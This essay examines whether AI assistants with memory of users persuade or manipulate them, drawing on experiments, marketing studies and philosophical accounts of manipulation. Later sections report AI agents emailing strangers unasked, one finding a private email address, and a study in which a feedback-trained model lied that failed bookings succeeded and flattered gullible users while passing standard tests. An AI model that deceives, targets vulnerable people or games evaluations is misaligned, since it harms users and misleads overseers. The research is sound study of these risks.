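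On the first day, people with personalised chatbots were less willing to take advice from them. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot may seem presumptuous if it appears to know someone so soon. This can't be the whole explanation, because the memory group's chatbot had no memories yet. But the researchers point out that it had the same instructions for personalising replies, which may have made its advice less appealing regardless of what it knew.

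This is the best evidence so far against the thin-data objection, but it doesn't test covert tailoring. The chatbots made their knowledge of the person obvious, and they gave advice rather than promoting a particular opinion. The five conversations also added up to less than two hours. The month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues found that memory made little difference to most outcomes, but that chatbot wasn't trying to persuade anyone either.

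A model with more information about someone won't necessarily use it well. *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (Cima, Miaschi and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 ways of generating replies to toxic comments on Reddit. Some versions of the model could use ten of the commenter's earlier posts, or a summary of twenty. Simple prompts that combined these posts with the current conversation produced replies that raters found more persuasive than generic ones. Several other ways of adding context made the replies worse. The model was small and several years old, and the results are ratings, so they don't show whether any commenter changed their mind.

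By contrast, the headset study by Wei and colleagues suggests that information about a person can make a chatbot more persuasive. Their chatbot received heart rate and pupil size data on how the person was reacting at that moment, which no questionnaire could supply. It moved people towards its position in 25 of 47 conversations with this data and 12 of 46 without it, which is about twice the share, or 3.2 times the odds. On average, opinions moved an extra 0.57 points on a seven-point scale.

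If knowledge of the person caused this, the effect is far larger than 0.43 points out of 100. But the study was tiny, and the chatbot received instructions to adapt its tone only when it also received the signals. It also asked fewer questions in those conversations, with question marks in 68% of its replies, compared with 92% when it had no signals. Perhaps a chatbot is more persuasive when it makes more assertions and asks fewer questions, even if it misreads the signals. Giving it another person's heart rate would have tested this.

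### An experiment that would decide it

A good test would start with many thousands of people who had used an assistant for at least a year and agreed to let researchers use their conversations. The AI would try to persuade each of them of something that they hadn't already discussed with it. At random, it would have one of four kinds of information:

1. nothing about the person;
2. their age, gender, education and politics;
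3. their full history with the assistant;
4. the full history of someone else of the same age, gender, education and politics.

Everything else would have to stay the same, including the model, the length of its messages and the number of factual claims. Whenever the AI had information about a person, the researchers would instruct it to tailor its arguments without revealing that information. Afterwards, they would ask people whether they had noticed anything personal, to check that the tailoring had stayed hidden. They would measure people's opinions and also an action that requires money or effort.

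If the thin-data objection is right, the AI should be clearly more persuasive with people's own histories than with their demographics. If people mostly respond to the same arguments, it should be about equally persuasive in the first three groups. The strangers' histories would test whether the information needs to be true of the person. If they worked as well as people's own, the benefit would come from the AI's more personal style.

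The experiment would need to be large. Suppose 60% of people would do what the AI asks after a generic conversation and 63% would after a tailored one. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the researchers would need about 4,100 people in each group, or more than 16,000 across four groups. Salvi and colleagues' study included 150 debates in which GPT-4 was given personal details about its opponent. With groups of that size and a yes-or-no outcome, an experiment would miss a rise from 60% to 70% more than half the time.

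Testing more than one topic would also be useful. A year of chats about family and food might help an AI sell Ines a subscription but not change her mind about rail fares, so finding no effect on policy views wouldn't rule out an effect on subscription renewals.

### From the laboratory to a campaign

None of these experiments took place in a real campaign. Participants knew they were in a study, and most were paid to read the messages or stay for the conversation. In the 77,000-person study, they could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but they stayed for seven on average. Hackenburg and colleagues still doubt that many people would choose to have long, fact-heavy political discussions with an AI outside a survey.

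A campaign's effect depends on how many people pay attention and how far each of them moves. Suppose a campaign invites 100,000 people to talk to its chatbot, 2% accept, and the conversation moves each participant 9 points. The average shift among everyone invited is 0.18 points. If personalised arguments move each participant an extra 0.43 points, that average rises by less than 0.01 points.

But a campaign could also tailor the invitation. If that raised the share of people who agree to talk from 2% to 3%, the average shift would rise from 0.18 to 0.27 points, even if the conversations were no more persuasive. An experiment that pays everyone to take part can't detect this benefit. Laboratory results could therefore greatly overstate the effect of AI persuasion in the real world and still understate how much of it is due to personalisation.

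There is little field evidence, and it is mixed. Meguellati and colleagues cite work by Matz and others on online mass persuasion, done before chatbots, which found that appeals matched to people's psychological traits changed their behaviour substantially. Cima and colleagues describe a field experiment by Bär and others in which an AI replied to hateful posts online. Replies tailored to the post could backfire and make people more toxic, while generic warnings reduced later hateful posts. Nobody was paid to read either kind of message. However, the tailored replies drew only on what someone had just written, not on a long history, and people who post abuse may be unusually hard to persuade.

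A company selling subscriptions can test whether knowing a customer makes its AI more persuasive much more easily than a campaign or a university can. It already has a year of Ines's conversations, and it can send different reminders to randomly chosen customers and see who renews, without having to publish the results.

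## What happens when the AI reveals what it knows?

The company could also mention the personal details in its messages to Ines. A reminder that brings up her grandmother's soup might make her feel recognised, or it might make her wonder why a sales message mentions her grandmother. Yazan and colleagues' experiment on flood defences comes closest to testing this, because their assistant openly mentioned the backgrounds of some people but not others.

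### Flood barriers explained through your hobby

Yazan and colleagues asked 407 people in Britain about their work or studies and their hobbies. Participants then read that Harborview, an invented city nobody could already have an opinion about, planned to install automatic flood barriers. Experts had listed the project's risks and recommended setting money aside for them, which would leave less for other public services. Participants decided whether to approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts' evaluation from 0 to 100.

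Participants then put questions to an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. It always drew on the same prewritten arguments that the experts had exaggerated the risks, and it didn't tell anyone what to decide. The researchers randomly varied how it presented these arguments. For half of the participants, it said it would explain things based on their background, then used analogies and terms from their job or hobby. Separately, for half of the participants it was warm, which meant praising their questions and adding emojis. Afterwards, everyone decided about the budget again and rated their confidence again.

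| Assistant | Average drop in confidence in the experts | Initial approvers who switched to rejecting the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral, no personal references | 11.5 points | 60% |
| Neutral, with personal references | 4.4 points | 54% |
| Warm, no personal references | 4.0 points | 58% |
| Warm, with personal references | 8.2 points | 56% |

The plain, neutral assistant was the most persuasive. Adding personal references made it about 7.6 points less persuasive after adjustment for differences between the groups (95% interval 1.0 to 14.2). Adding only warmth reduced its persuasiveness by about as much. If the two effects had added up, people who got both would have ended up about 3 points more confident in the experts than they started. Instead, their confidence fell by 8.2 points, which is not detectably different from the result for the plain assistant.

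Personal references made the assistant less persuasive when it was otherwise formal. Averaged over both tones, they reduced persuasion by only 1.7 points, which could easily be chance, so these results don't show that personal references put people off in general.

People's decisions did not differ detectably between the four groups. Overall, 57% of those who had approved the budget switched to rejecting it, while 9.5% of those who had rejected it switched the other way. But each group had only about 70 initial approvers, so the experiment would miss a real gap of 15 percentage points more than half the time. Yazan and colleagues also suggest that a shift of a few points in confidence may be too small to change a yes-or-no decision.

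### Why the references may have backfired

One explanation is that the references distracted people from the argument. They lengthened the average reply from about 98 words to 119 without adding anything about the budget. Psychologists have found that irrelevant details can weaken the effect of relevant ones. For example, if an assistant compares a flood barrier to a goalkeeper, a football fan may remember only the goalkeeper.

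The replies with references were also easier to read. When the researchers adjusted for length and readability, the separate losses from references and from warmth were no longer statistically significant. However, the references had changed length and readability, so the adjustment can't show which of them mattered. To find out, another experiment would have to give everyone replies of the same length.

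Length can't explain the whole pattern, because the references added just as many words to the warm replies without making them less persuasive. Yazan and colleagues suggest that a personal remark fits a chatty assistant but seems out of place from a formal one.

People may also have seen the references as a persuasion tactic. The plain assistant scored highest on "competent trust", at 5.1 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.8 or 4.9 for the others, though this difference could be chance. Despite the measure's name, people rated whether the assistant was honest and unbiased and had integrity, so a lower score would suggest suspicion more than doubts about ability. But nobody asked participants whether they thought the assistant was trying to manipulate them, or whether the references felt uncanny.

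Participants probably weren't shocked that the assistant knew their hobbies. They had typed their hobbies in a few minutes earlier, and the researchers had told the reference groups that the assistant would use them. But this notice, which the other groups didn't get, may have put people on their guard.

Mentioning someone's job or hobby also shows very little knowledge of them. The assistant could give thousands of gardeners the same analogy, and using it doesn't show that the assistant remembered anything or paid attention. For Ines, the equivalent would be an assistant that compared its subscription terms to a plum cake. The booklet gives her something she wanted, while the gardening analogy only makes an explanation longer. The experiment is good evidence that mentioning personal details doesn't automatically make an AI more persuasive, but weak evidence about a gift like Ines's.

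### Learning that the AI is watching

Halfway through the virtual-reality study by Wei and colleagues, the experimenter told participants that the chatbot could read their heart rate and pupil size. The chatbot never showed them what it had inferred from these signals.

People who could compare replies easily noticed when the chatbot adapted its tone. In a preliminary test, four researchers judged whether the chatbot had adapted each reply to the person's emotions, without knowing how it had produced the reply. They said it had in 251 of 252 judgements when the chatbot had the signals and was instructed to use them, but in only 7 of 252 when it had the signals alone.

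Participants in the main study saw only the replies addressed to them and found the adaptation much harder to spot. One participant, who knew about the sensing by then, said, "I couldn't really tell what it was doing with it."

Participants rated the chatbot as less persuasive after the announcement. Adjusted for whether it was using the signals, its average rating was 2.8 and 3.2 out of 7 in the first two conversations, then 2.0 and 2.1 in the two after the announcement. In one of those later conversations, the chatbot received no signals, although participants believed that it did. Their opinions still moved towards its position by about the same amount in both halves of the study.

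So people seem to have become more critical of the chatbot without becoming harder to persuade. Conversely, one participant thought the chatbot's points were valid but didn't change their mind, because they already held a strong opinion. The study is small, so this only hints that awareness of an influence and resistance to it don't always go together. If this is right, telling Ines that her assistant uses her past conversations might make her think less of its reminders without making her less likely to act on them.

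### Seeing through it and pushing back

Wei and colleagues suggest that *persuasion knowledge* could explain the lower ratings, though they didn't measure it. The term, from a 1994 paper by Marian Friestad and Peter Wright, means people's understanding of when and how others try to influence them. When people recognise a tactic, they interpret the same behaviour differently. For example, a car dealer who asks about your children seems friendly until you realise he is working out which car to try to sell you.

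Reactance is more like an urge than a judgement, and it can make people refuse a request they might otherwise have accepted. In *Unraveling the personalization paradox*, Aguirre, Mahr and colleagues (2015) point out that a personalised message can threaten people's freedom to avoid being closely watched as well as their freedom to choose.

Ines could have persuasion knowledge without reactance. She might realise that the booklet is meant to get her to renew, and renew anyway because she likes it. In Malmendier and Schmidt's study in Munich, decision makers favoured sellers who gave them tokens, even though nearly all of them knew what the tokens were for. If she also felt reactance, Ines might cancel an assistant she finds useful because renewing would feel like giving in.

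Reactance and persuasion knowledge also call for different remedies. The company could reduce reactance by making it easy to cancel or to delete memories, which would give Ines back some control. Aguirre and colleagues cite an experiment by Catherine Tucker in which personalised adverts became more effective after people got more control over their privacy. Such controls would do less about persuasion knowledge, because Ines would still know why the booklet arrived. To address that, the company might do better to be open about its motive, or to wait longer before asking her to renew.

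### Adverts that get too personal

Marketing researchers have studied these reactions since well before chatbots. Tiffany Barnett White of the University of Illinois led a study in which undergraduates responded to marketing emails. Some emails contained little more than a name and home town, while others mentioned details such as what the person liked to read or cook. The amount of personal information mattered less than whether the offer was valuable and whether the email explained how the information related to it. White told the University of Illinois News Bureau that "people bristle at personalization just for the sake of personalization."

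Reactance occurred mostly among people who didn't think the service would be very useful to them. People who expected it to be useful had less need of an explanation. If this applies to assistants, the company's most satisfied customers should be the least bothered by a personal detail in a renewal reminder, while those thinking of leaving may find it pushy. The study measured whether students said they would click, so it may not predict what paying customers would do.

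Aguirre and colleagues measured real clicks on three Facebook adverts for a financial company in the Netherlands and three for a brand of dog food. In each set, one advert had no personalisation. Another targeted people who had said they liked financial services or dogs. The most personal advert also had content that reflected the person's age, gender and location.

| Advert | Clicks per 100,000 views, financial company | Clicks per 100,000 views, dog food |
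|---|---|---|
| Not personalised | 17 | 47 |
| Targeted by interest | 77 | 64 |
| Personal details in the advert | 32 | 33 |

Choosing the right audience seems to have helped, while putting more personal details into the advert reduced clicks by about half. This is close to a comparison between tailoring a message covertly and showing people what you know about them. But people shown different adverts may have differed in other ways, and the adverts ran for only five days. The dog food advert's gain from targeting could be due to chance.

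The researchers suspected that people were reacting to how the company had obtained their information. In a follow-up experiment, 120 people read an article about Facebook's use of personal data for adverts. Some read that users knew about this, and others read that they didn't. Everyone then imagined sending a friend a private message about car loans and seeing an advert for loans afterwards. For some, the advert closely matched the message.

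When the article said that users knew about the data collection, the closer match raised people's interest in clicking from 2.7 to 4.4 on a seven-point scale. When it said that users didn't know, interest hardly changed, from 2.9 to 3.2, but people felt more exposed and vulnerable after the closer match, averaging 4.6 compared with 3.7. So secrecy cancelled the benefit of a personal advert, but didn't make people less interested in it than in a less personal one. The scenario was imagined, and the participants who read that data collection was open had not agreed to anything themselves.

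People may also get used to seeing what companies know. Aguirre and colleagues studied a Dutch financial services provider's personalised advertising around January 2013, when the government began to enforce a law requiring websites to tell visitors about tracking and get their permission. Clicks fell by 11% at first, but after nine weeks they had risen above their earlier level. The study covered one company and had no comparison group, so the changes may have had other causes, such as people's finances after Christmas.

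### The right information from the wrong place

In everyday life, we care about how people learn things about us. You might tell two friends that you are trying to lose weight, but mind if one told the other. You might also mind if a friend guessed it and said so, even if the guess was right. Kim, Barasz and John (2019), in *Why Am I Seeing This Ad?*, tested whether people apply similar rules to companies.

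In the first study, 149 people rated how acceptable they found 30 ways of using personal data to choose adverts on Facebook. On a seven-point scale, they rated the use of information from Facebook itself higher (4.6 on average) than the use of information from other websites (3.1). They also rated the use of information that users had stated (4.1) higher than the use of information that Facebook had inferred (3.1).

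In the next experiment, 449 people browsed films and then saw the same advert for an online bookshop, some with a line explaining why they were seeing it. Average interest in the shop was 3.9 out of 7 with no explanation, 3.6 among people told that the advert was based on their clicks within the same site, and 2.8 among those told that the clicks came from another site. A similar experiment with an art gallery gave averages of 3.0 with no explanation, 3.1 when the explanation mentioned information the person had stated, and 2.5 when it mentioned information the company had inferred.

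Because the adverts were identical, people weren't reacting to how well the adverts fitted them. In separate tests, people expected the acceptable and unacceptable methods to produce equally suitable adverts. The experiments therefore isolate the effect of revealing where information came from better than the Facebook adverts do. But the participants had no relationship with the bookshop or the gallery, and the experiments measured interest rather than purchases.

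Kim and colleagues then worked with two loyalty schemes whose members could spend their points on a website. On one site, a random half of the 9,079 users saw a list headed "Recommended based on your clicks on our site" instead of "Recommended". This raised the list's click rate from about 9% to 10% and the time people spent looking at the products by a third. On the other site, with 1,862 users, the new heading referred to what people had "shared with us", and the click rate rose from about 8% to 12%.

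Spending on the recommended products rose by more than a third on the first site, though the evidence for this is weaker than for clicks. On the second, spending was lower with the new heading, but the difference could easily be due to chance. So revealing the source of information can attract attention on a site people already use, but whether it makes them buy more isn't clear. The researchers attribute the extra clicks to members' trust in the loyalty schemes, but they didn't test the same headings on a site that people distrusted.

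The evidence from other studies is less clear. In an experiment by De Keyzer, Dens and De Pelsmacker, people who saw a social media advert as more personalised found it less intrusive, which surprised the researchers. But people may be more likely to describe an advert as personal when they already like it. *Examining the (In)effectiveness of Personalized Communication* randomly gave 289 people either a generic newsletter or one of four kinds of personalised newsletter. The personalised ones were no more persuasive, although people's responses depended partly on how much they worried about privacy.

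### A Christmas of unwanted thanks

In December 2025, AI agents sent unsolicited personal messages to hundreds of people. The agents were part of AI Village, a project in which the non-profit Sage gives AI models their own computers and email accounts and sets them goals. According to AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), the goal for Christmas week was to do as many acts of kindness as possible. An act counted only if the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it.

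The agents mostly sent thank-you emails. One went to Rob Pike, a software engineer who helped create the programming language Go. *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"* (Willison, 2025) reproduces the message, which also praised his part in inventing UTF-8, a standard way of storing text on computers, and his work on two text editors and two books. The message described Pike in recognisable detail, but he responded with a furious public post, writing, "I can't remember the last time I was this angry."

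Rich Hickey, who created the programming language Clojure, got a similar email. In *Thanks AI!*, he called it "the best wishes of an idiot robot" and compared it to a child's homework. Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python, replied "Stop", according to AI Digest. Another developer, Dan Abramov, asked the agents to discuss among themselves how spamming people wasn't kind.

These reactions show that true and specific praise isn't enough to make people welcome a message. We can't tell whether the specific details made things worse, because nobody sent similar people a vaguer email for comparison. Pike's and Hickey's objections also went far beyond an AI knowing about their work. Pike's post attacked the industry's spending and its effects on the planet and society. Hickey's complaints included copying people's work, destroying entry-level jobs and replacing human customer support. Hawking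 notes in *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agent's Unsolicited 'Act of Kindness'* that Pike was already sceptical of the hype about language models.

The people who react publicly are also unlikely to be typical. If the agents sent 300 emails, the four complaints above would represent just over 1% of recipients. AI Digest mentions one confirmed warm reply, from someone with a chair-caning business, though an AI wrote that summary and it may contain errors. The other 295 people could have been pleased, annoyed or unaware of the email. At least one email said no reply was needed, which makes silence even harder to interpret.

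The praise was also weak evidence of attention, because the agents could find Pike's achievements in public sources. His email address was slightly harder to find. Willison found that the agent had added a short ending to the web address of some of Pike's published code, a technique that can reveal the author's email address. Pike hadn't given the project his address or had any previous contact with it.

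AI Village's co-creator, Adam Binksmith, responded by telling the agents to stop sending unsolicited emails. He told Willison that recipients had reacted more negatively than the team would have predicted. The agents had in effect asked only for appreciation, so we can't tell whether their praise would have made anyone more likely to grant a request, though Pike probably wouldn't have granted one.

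An unsolicited email from an AI can be received better. In February 2026, an AI agent built by a Stanford student emailed the philosopher Henry Shevlin about a paper he had just published on whether AI models can tell if they are conscious. The agent discussed the paper and related its argument to its own situation. Fast Company's *What happens when an AI agent decides to email you* reports that Shevlin found the message sophisticated and replied. Two other researchers the agent contacted did not reply.

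Shevlin studies AI for a living, so he was probably more interested in an email from an AI than Pike would have been. The agent also responded to the content of his work instead of listing his achievements. Either could explain the philosopher's friendly reaction, which is no more representative than the angry reactions of a few programmers.

### When a personal detail is likely to be welcome

Openness about data collection seems to make people more comfortable with personal messages, but doesn't guarantee that the messages will persuade them. Yazan and colleagues' participants knew the assistant would use their hobbies, but the references still made the neutral version less persuasive. A general agreement to data collection may also fail to cover a particular use. Ines may have switched on memory so the assistant would remember her nut allergy, without expecting it to use her grandmother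 to sell her a subscription.

The source of the information matters too. Ines told the assistant about the caraway herself, and the same assistant used it in the booklet, so she is fairly likely to accept it, based on Kim and colleagues' findings. She might feel differently about a tenth recipe that the assistant had found in her emails, even if it was the best one. A remark that she still seemed to be grieving would be even riskier, because she never said so.

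People probably react better to an AI revealing what it knows if they already have a relationship with it, though no experiment here has varied this directly. The loyalty scheme members already used the sites that showed them personal recommendations, while the programmers had never dealt with AI Village. In the five-day study by Akbulut and colleagues, personalisation made people less willing to take a chatbot's advice on the first day, but not on later days. After a year with her assistant, Ines might find it stranger if it forgot her grandmother than if it mentioned her.

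The relevance of the facts may explain the sharpest conflict in the evidence. Rahman and colleagues' chatbot also named facts about people's lives, but it made them more likely to follow its advice on stocks. A person's job and income have some bearing on how they should invest, but a hobby has none on how much a city should spend on flood risks. Rahman and colleagues' chatbot also used the facts to change its arguments, while Yazan and colleagues kept the arguments the same. Researchers could test which difference matters by having one chatbot make the same case while mentioning both relevant and irrelevant facts about people.

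The company could avoid some of these problems by asking Ines whether she would like it to collect her grandmother's recipes. She would then know what it was using and could refuse, which could make the booklet less intrusive. She might also appreciate the booklet more, since people tend to prefer gifts they have asked for. But it would no longer be a surprise, and she might see it as part of the service she already pays for and so feel that she owes less for it.

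## When is it manipulation, and what limits it?

A company may be manipulating Ines if it sends her a booklet of her grandmother's recipes without asking, a week before it wants her to renew. It would have little to hide if it asked her before collecting them. Philosophers disagree about what counts as manipulation, and the booklet would qualify under some of their definitions but not others.

### Four accounts of manipulation

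The booklet is in plain view, so it doesn't seem manipulative by one influential definition. In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as hidden influence on someone's decisions. Suppose a man loves martinis but shouldn't drink. Some friends parade martinis in front of him. Others, who know he worries about his weight, quietly post articles about the calories in alcohol where he will see them. Susser and colleagues argue that only the second group manipulates him, because he doesn't know what they are doing, even though they lead him to the better decision.

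But a message can be visible while its purpose is hidden. Smokers can tell roughly why cigarette packets carry graphic health warnings. If they learned that the alcohol industry had bribed officials to introduce the warnings so that people would drink instead of smoking, they would rightly feel manipulated. So it matters what Ines can reasonably assume about the booklet. Its purpose is hidden if she takes it for ordinary helpfulness and the company chose it to make refusing awkward. But if the cover reads "We made this in the hope that you'll renew", the purpose is open, and on this account the booklet doesn't manipulate her, however guilty she feels. Susser and colleagues would say that she gave in to a bad reason or, if she couldn't resist, that the company coerced her.

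The quiet reminder about lost conversations is more manipulative by their account. Ines knows that the company sends reminders to get renewals, but not that it based this one on her fear of losing family things. Susser and colleagues call the practices of Cambridge Analytica, a political advertising firm, manipulative for much the same reason. The firm set out to exploit individual voters' weaknesses, and few voters would have known that it had tailored an advert to them.

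Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, argues that manipulation doesn't have to be hidden. In one example, an online marketer called Zaire sees more and more adverts for baby products as her 30th birthday approaches. She knows exactly how and why companies are targeting her, yet she starts to wonder whether she should have children after all. Klenk also objects that if manipulation had to be hidden, whether a company manipulates a customer would depend on how observant the customer is. Politicians could then claim to fight manipulation by teaching customers to be suspicious, while leaving the company alone.

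Malmendier and Schmidt's buying game gives Klenk some support, because the tokens worked even on people who knew what they were for.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein doesn't require secrecy either. In a definition that Susser and colleagues quote, he calls an influence manipulative to the extent that it doesn't sufficiently engage or appeal to someone's "capacity for reflection and deliberation". This makes manipulation a matter of degree. Ines has plenty of chance to think if the renewal notice comes a week after the booklet and states the price clearly, but much less if there is a "Renew now" button under the soup recipe.

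It is hard to say how much deliberation is enough, since many harmless influences involve very little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives the example of dressing up for a date, which few people would call manipulation even though it is poor evidence of what someone is like day to day.

In a 1996 paper, the philosopher Robert Noggle argued that there are ideals for people's beliefs, desires and emotions, and that manipulating people means trying to make them fall short of those ideals. Under these ideals, beliefs should be true, emotions should suit the situation, and people should pay most attention to what matters most for their choice.

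On this account, the company can let Ines feel grateful for nine good recipes without manipulating her. But it manipulates her if it tries to make her feel that she owes it a year's loyalty for recipes that cost it almost nothing, to convince her that the assistant misses her grandmother's stories, or to keep her thinking about soup when she should be comparing prices.

In Noggle's 1996 account, the influencer's own standards determine whether a belief or feeling is faulty, so a marketing manager who sincerely thought customers owed the company that much loyalty wouldn't be manipulating anyone. Other philosophers consider whether the belief or feeling really is faulty. In 2025 Noggle extended the account to cover pressure, which can make people act against their better judgement. For example, Ines might know she can't afford the subscription but renew because saying no after such a present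 feels unbearable.

Klenk's own account concerns how the influencer chooses a method. You act manipulatively if you want someone to do something and don't care whether your method reveals any reasons they may have to do it. So even if the company sincerely believed that Ines would benefit from renewing, it would be manipulating her if it picked the booklet purely because booklets raise renewals, and would have sent unrelated pictures if those had worked better. It would not be manipulating her if it picked the booklet to show her what a year of memory can do.

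Klenk accepts that this definition is broad and includes parents who use whatever works to get small children to do things, and he doesn't assume that manipulation is always wrong. The definition is also hard for outsiders to apply, because two companies could send identical booklets for different reasons.

### Changing the example

None of these philosophers discusses such a booklet, so the verdicts below are inferences from their definitions.

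| Version of the booklet | Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | Too little deliberation (Sunstein) | Faulty beliefs or feelings (Noggle) | Careless method (Klenk) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company sends it to raise renewals and doesn't say so | Yes, unless she can easily guess | Probably not, if she has a week to think | Only if the company wants her to feel too indebted | Yes, if it would have sent anything that worked |
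| The same, but the cover states the purpose | No | Probably not | Only if the company wants her to feel too indebted | Yes, if it would have sent anything that worked |
| The company sends it with the request on the anniversary of her grandmother's death, because she will be upset | Yes, if she doesn't know why it chose that day | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The company has the assistant invent four recipes and pass them off as remembered | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
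| The assistant makes it as ordinary help, and every customer happens to get a renewal notice that week | No | Probably not | No | No |

Whether persuasion is manipulative depends largely on motive. If the assistant made the booklet as ordinary help, Ines might feel just as indebted and be just as likely to renew, but it seems wrong to say anyone manipulated her. An experiment that counts renewals can therefore show how much a booklet increases them, but not whether it is manipulative.

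Stating the purpose matters most to Susser and colleagues and hardly at all to Klenk. Disclosure may therefore not settle the problem, since a company could be completely open about a tactic and keep using it because it works.

Timing matters most on Sunstein's account. The effect of a gift may fade, so the company has a reason to ask quickly, but Ines would think more clearly if it waited.

Whether an inaccuracy counts as manipulation depends partly on intent. If the assistant gets four recipes wrong by mistake, Ines ends up with the same false beliefs as if it had invented them, but nobody tried to mislead her. Susser and colleagues require the influencer to hide something intentionally, and Noggle requires an attempt to mislead. A company would have a weaker excuse if it knew its memory system was unreliable and still had the assistant present every quantity as certain. Marking the guesses,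 as Ines's assistant did, avoids presenting them as certain.

Susser and colleagues argue that exploiting a vulnerability makes an influence more effective, but isn't what makes it manipulative. They discuss a leaked Facebook document from 2017 that, according to an Australian newspaper, described how advertisers could reach teenagers when they felt "worthless" or "insecure". Facebook denied offering this. An assistant wouldn't need to work out Ines's mood from her posts, because she often tells it how she is.

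### Friends and good doctors

Friends also show that they understand us, and we trust them more for it. A doctor who remembers that you are afraid of needles and mentions it before recommending an injection is being a good doctor. It would be strange to call the same behaviour manipulation whenever an AI assistant does it.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that showing that you know someone is manipulative in itself, which none of the four accounts implies. But you have other reasons to trust the doctor. What she knows about you is relevant to whether you need the injection, she has a professional duty to you, and she may gain nothing if you agree. The assistant's recall of the caraway gives Ines no such reasons to trust its advice.

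Doctors can also misuse their patients' trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a case from a 1986 book by Faden, Beauchamp and King, in which a doctor makes clear that he or she will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced, but takes it to stay on good terms with the doctor. Faden, Beauchamp and King call this manipulation, even though the patient needs the drug. An assistant would be doing something similar if it sounded hurt when Ines let her subscription lapse. De Freitas and colleagues found companion apps that already do this kind of thing, sending pleading messages to users who say goodbye.

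In a 2025 book, the philosopher Shlomo Cohen defends friends differently, arguing that manipulation isn't typically bad because people constantly use small non-rational influences to calm each other's insecurities and make conversation less awkward. If this is right, the booklet could be manipulative but harmless. However, the booklet comes before a request for $20 a month, while friends who put you at ease usually aren't about to ask you for money.

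The company might also argue that it can't avoid influencing Ines. An assistant with a memory must either mention her life or leave it out, and either choice will affect her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar defence with the example of a crowded train. Jones can't help bumping into other passengers on the way to a job interview, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival candidate out of the door just before it closes.

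### How an assistant could learn to manipulate

This could happen without anyone at the company planning it. Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned it a reward. If the reward is users' approval, the model may learn to get it in ways nobody wanted.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. The researchers trained the model to respond more as it had in the best-rated conversations and less as it had in the worst-rated ones, then repeated the process.

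Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, users asked the model to make bookings, but its booking tool returned an error that they couldn't see. Users gave poor ratings when the model admitted the failure, so it learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded.

The researchers then tried a more realistic mix of users for conversations about personal problems. Only 2% were "gameable", meaning they would reward the model for encouraging harmful behaviour. The model also saw a record of each user's history, labelled as AI memory. It learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the gameable users while behaving well with the other 98%.

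In one pair of tests, a man called Mateo describes yelling at his sous-chef and snapping at his wife. When the memory portrays him as independent, the model offers to help him explore the causes of his anger, but when the memory portrays him as gullible, the model calls his staff and family weak and blames them for his stress.

A hypothetical example shows how a few gameable users are enough for targeted flattery to win more approval than honesty. Suppose a model has 1,000 users, 20 of them gameable. If it is honest with everyone, it pleases 80% of the ordinary users and 20% of the gameable ones, 788 people in total. If it flatters everyone, it pleases 30% of the ordinary users and 90% of the gameable ones, 312 in total. If it flatters only the gameable users and is honest with the rest, it pleases 802. Training on approval will therefore favour the targeted approach, provided the model can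 distinguish the two groups.

An assistant's user model could make that easier. If training rewarded renewals, and grieving users renewed more often after the assistant mentioned someone they had lost, the assistant could learn to bring up Ines's grandmother when that would make Ines more likely to renew.

Williams and colleagues found this behaviour hard to detect and remove. The model that targeted 2% of users scored about the same as the original model on standard tests of flattery and toxicity. Adding ordinary safety examples, even as 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harm but improved some test scores. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings. But in the booking setting, the trained model stopped lying about errors and started talking users out of booking. For example, it warned one person who wanted a film festival pass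 that reading subtitles could be tiring.

These results show what training on approval can produce, but not how often real products behave this way. The model was far weaker than today's models, and the memory described some users as gullible, which made them easy for the model to identify. The researchers argue only that a small share of real users might plausibly give ratings like these. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), a later study of models competing for simulated audiences, suggests that real people might reduce the problem because they can use outside knowledge to penalise made-up claims. That would help more against fake bookings than against flattery or a well-chosen present, which people enjoy and have no reason to check.

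In April 2025, in a milder case involving a real product, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that had made the model excessively flattering. The company later said a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed.

Approval may also become a worse guide over time. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) uses the term "preference laundering" for what happens when a system gradually shapes people's wishes to suit its own ends while seeming to serve them. If the assistant taught Ines to expect regular surprises from her past, her delight at the next one would be weak evidence that such surprises were good for her.

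Accounts of manipulation that require a manipulator have trouble explaining manipulation that nobody planned. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) argues that manipulation can emerge from design choices and reinforcement learning without any intent by the model. Susser and colleagues think that manipulation has to be intentional, but they also describe "manipulative practices", strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. Training an assistant only on approval might be one, now that the risk is known. Klenk's account covers this case more easily, because such training disregards whether a reply reveals good reasons.

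### Company rules and the law

Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026 and uses it in training. The company tells Claude not to exploit people's psychological weaknesses or bypass their rational agency, and to appeal to their emotions only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. As a rough test, it tells Claude that something has probably gone wrong if Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone. An assistant that followed these rules could still make the booklet, but it should be willing to tell Ines why the booklet came a week before the renewal request.

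In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, around five values, which include honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI wants its models to serve what people value, and it treats instructions as usually the clearest sign of that. Ines's complaint that nobody wrote down the plum cake recipe suggests that she would value a booklet, even though she never asked for one, but she said nothing to suggest that she values being talked into another year.

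Anthropic therefore judges influence mainly by its method, while OpenAI looks mainly at whose aims the model serves. Both companies are describing goals that training may not achieve. Williams and colleagues also started with a model that had learned to behave safely.

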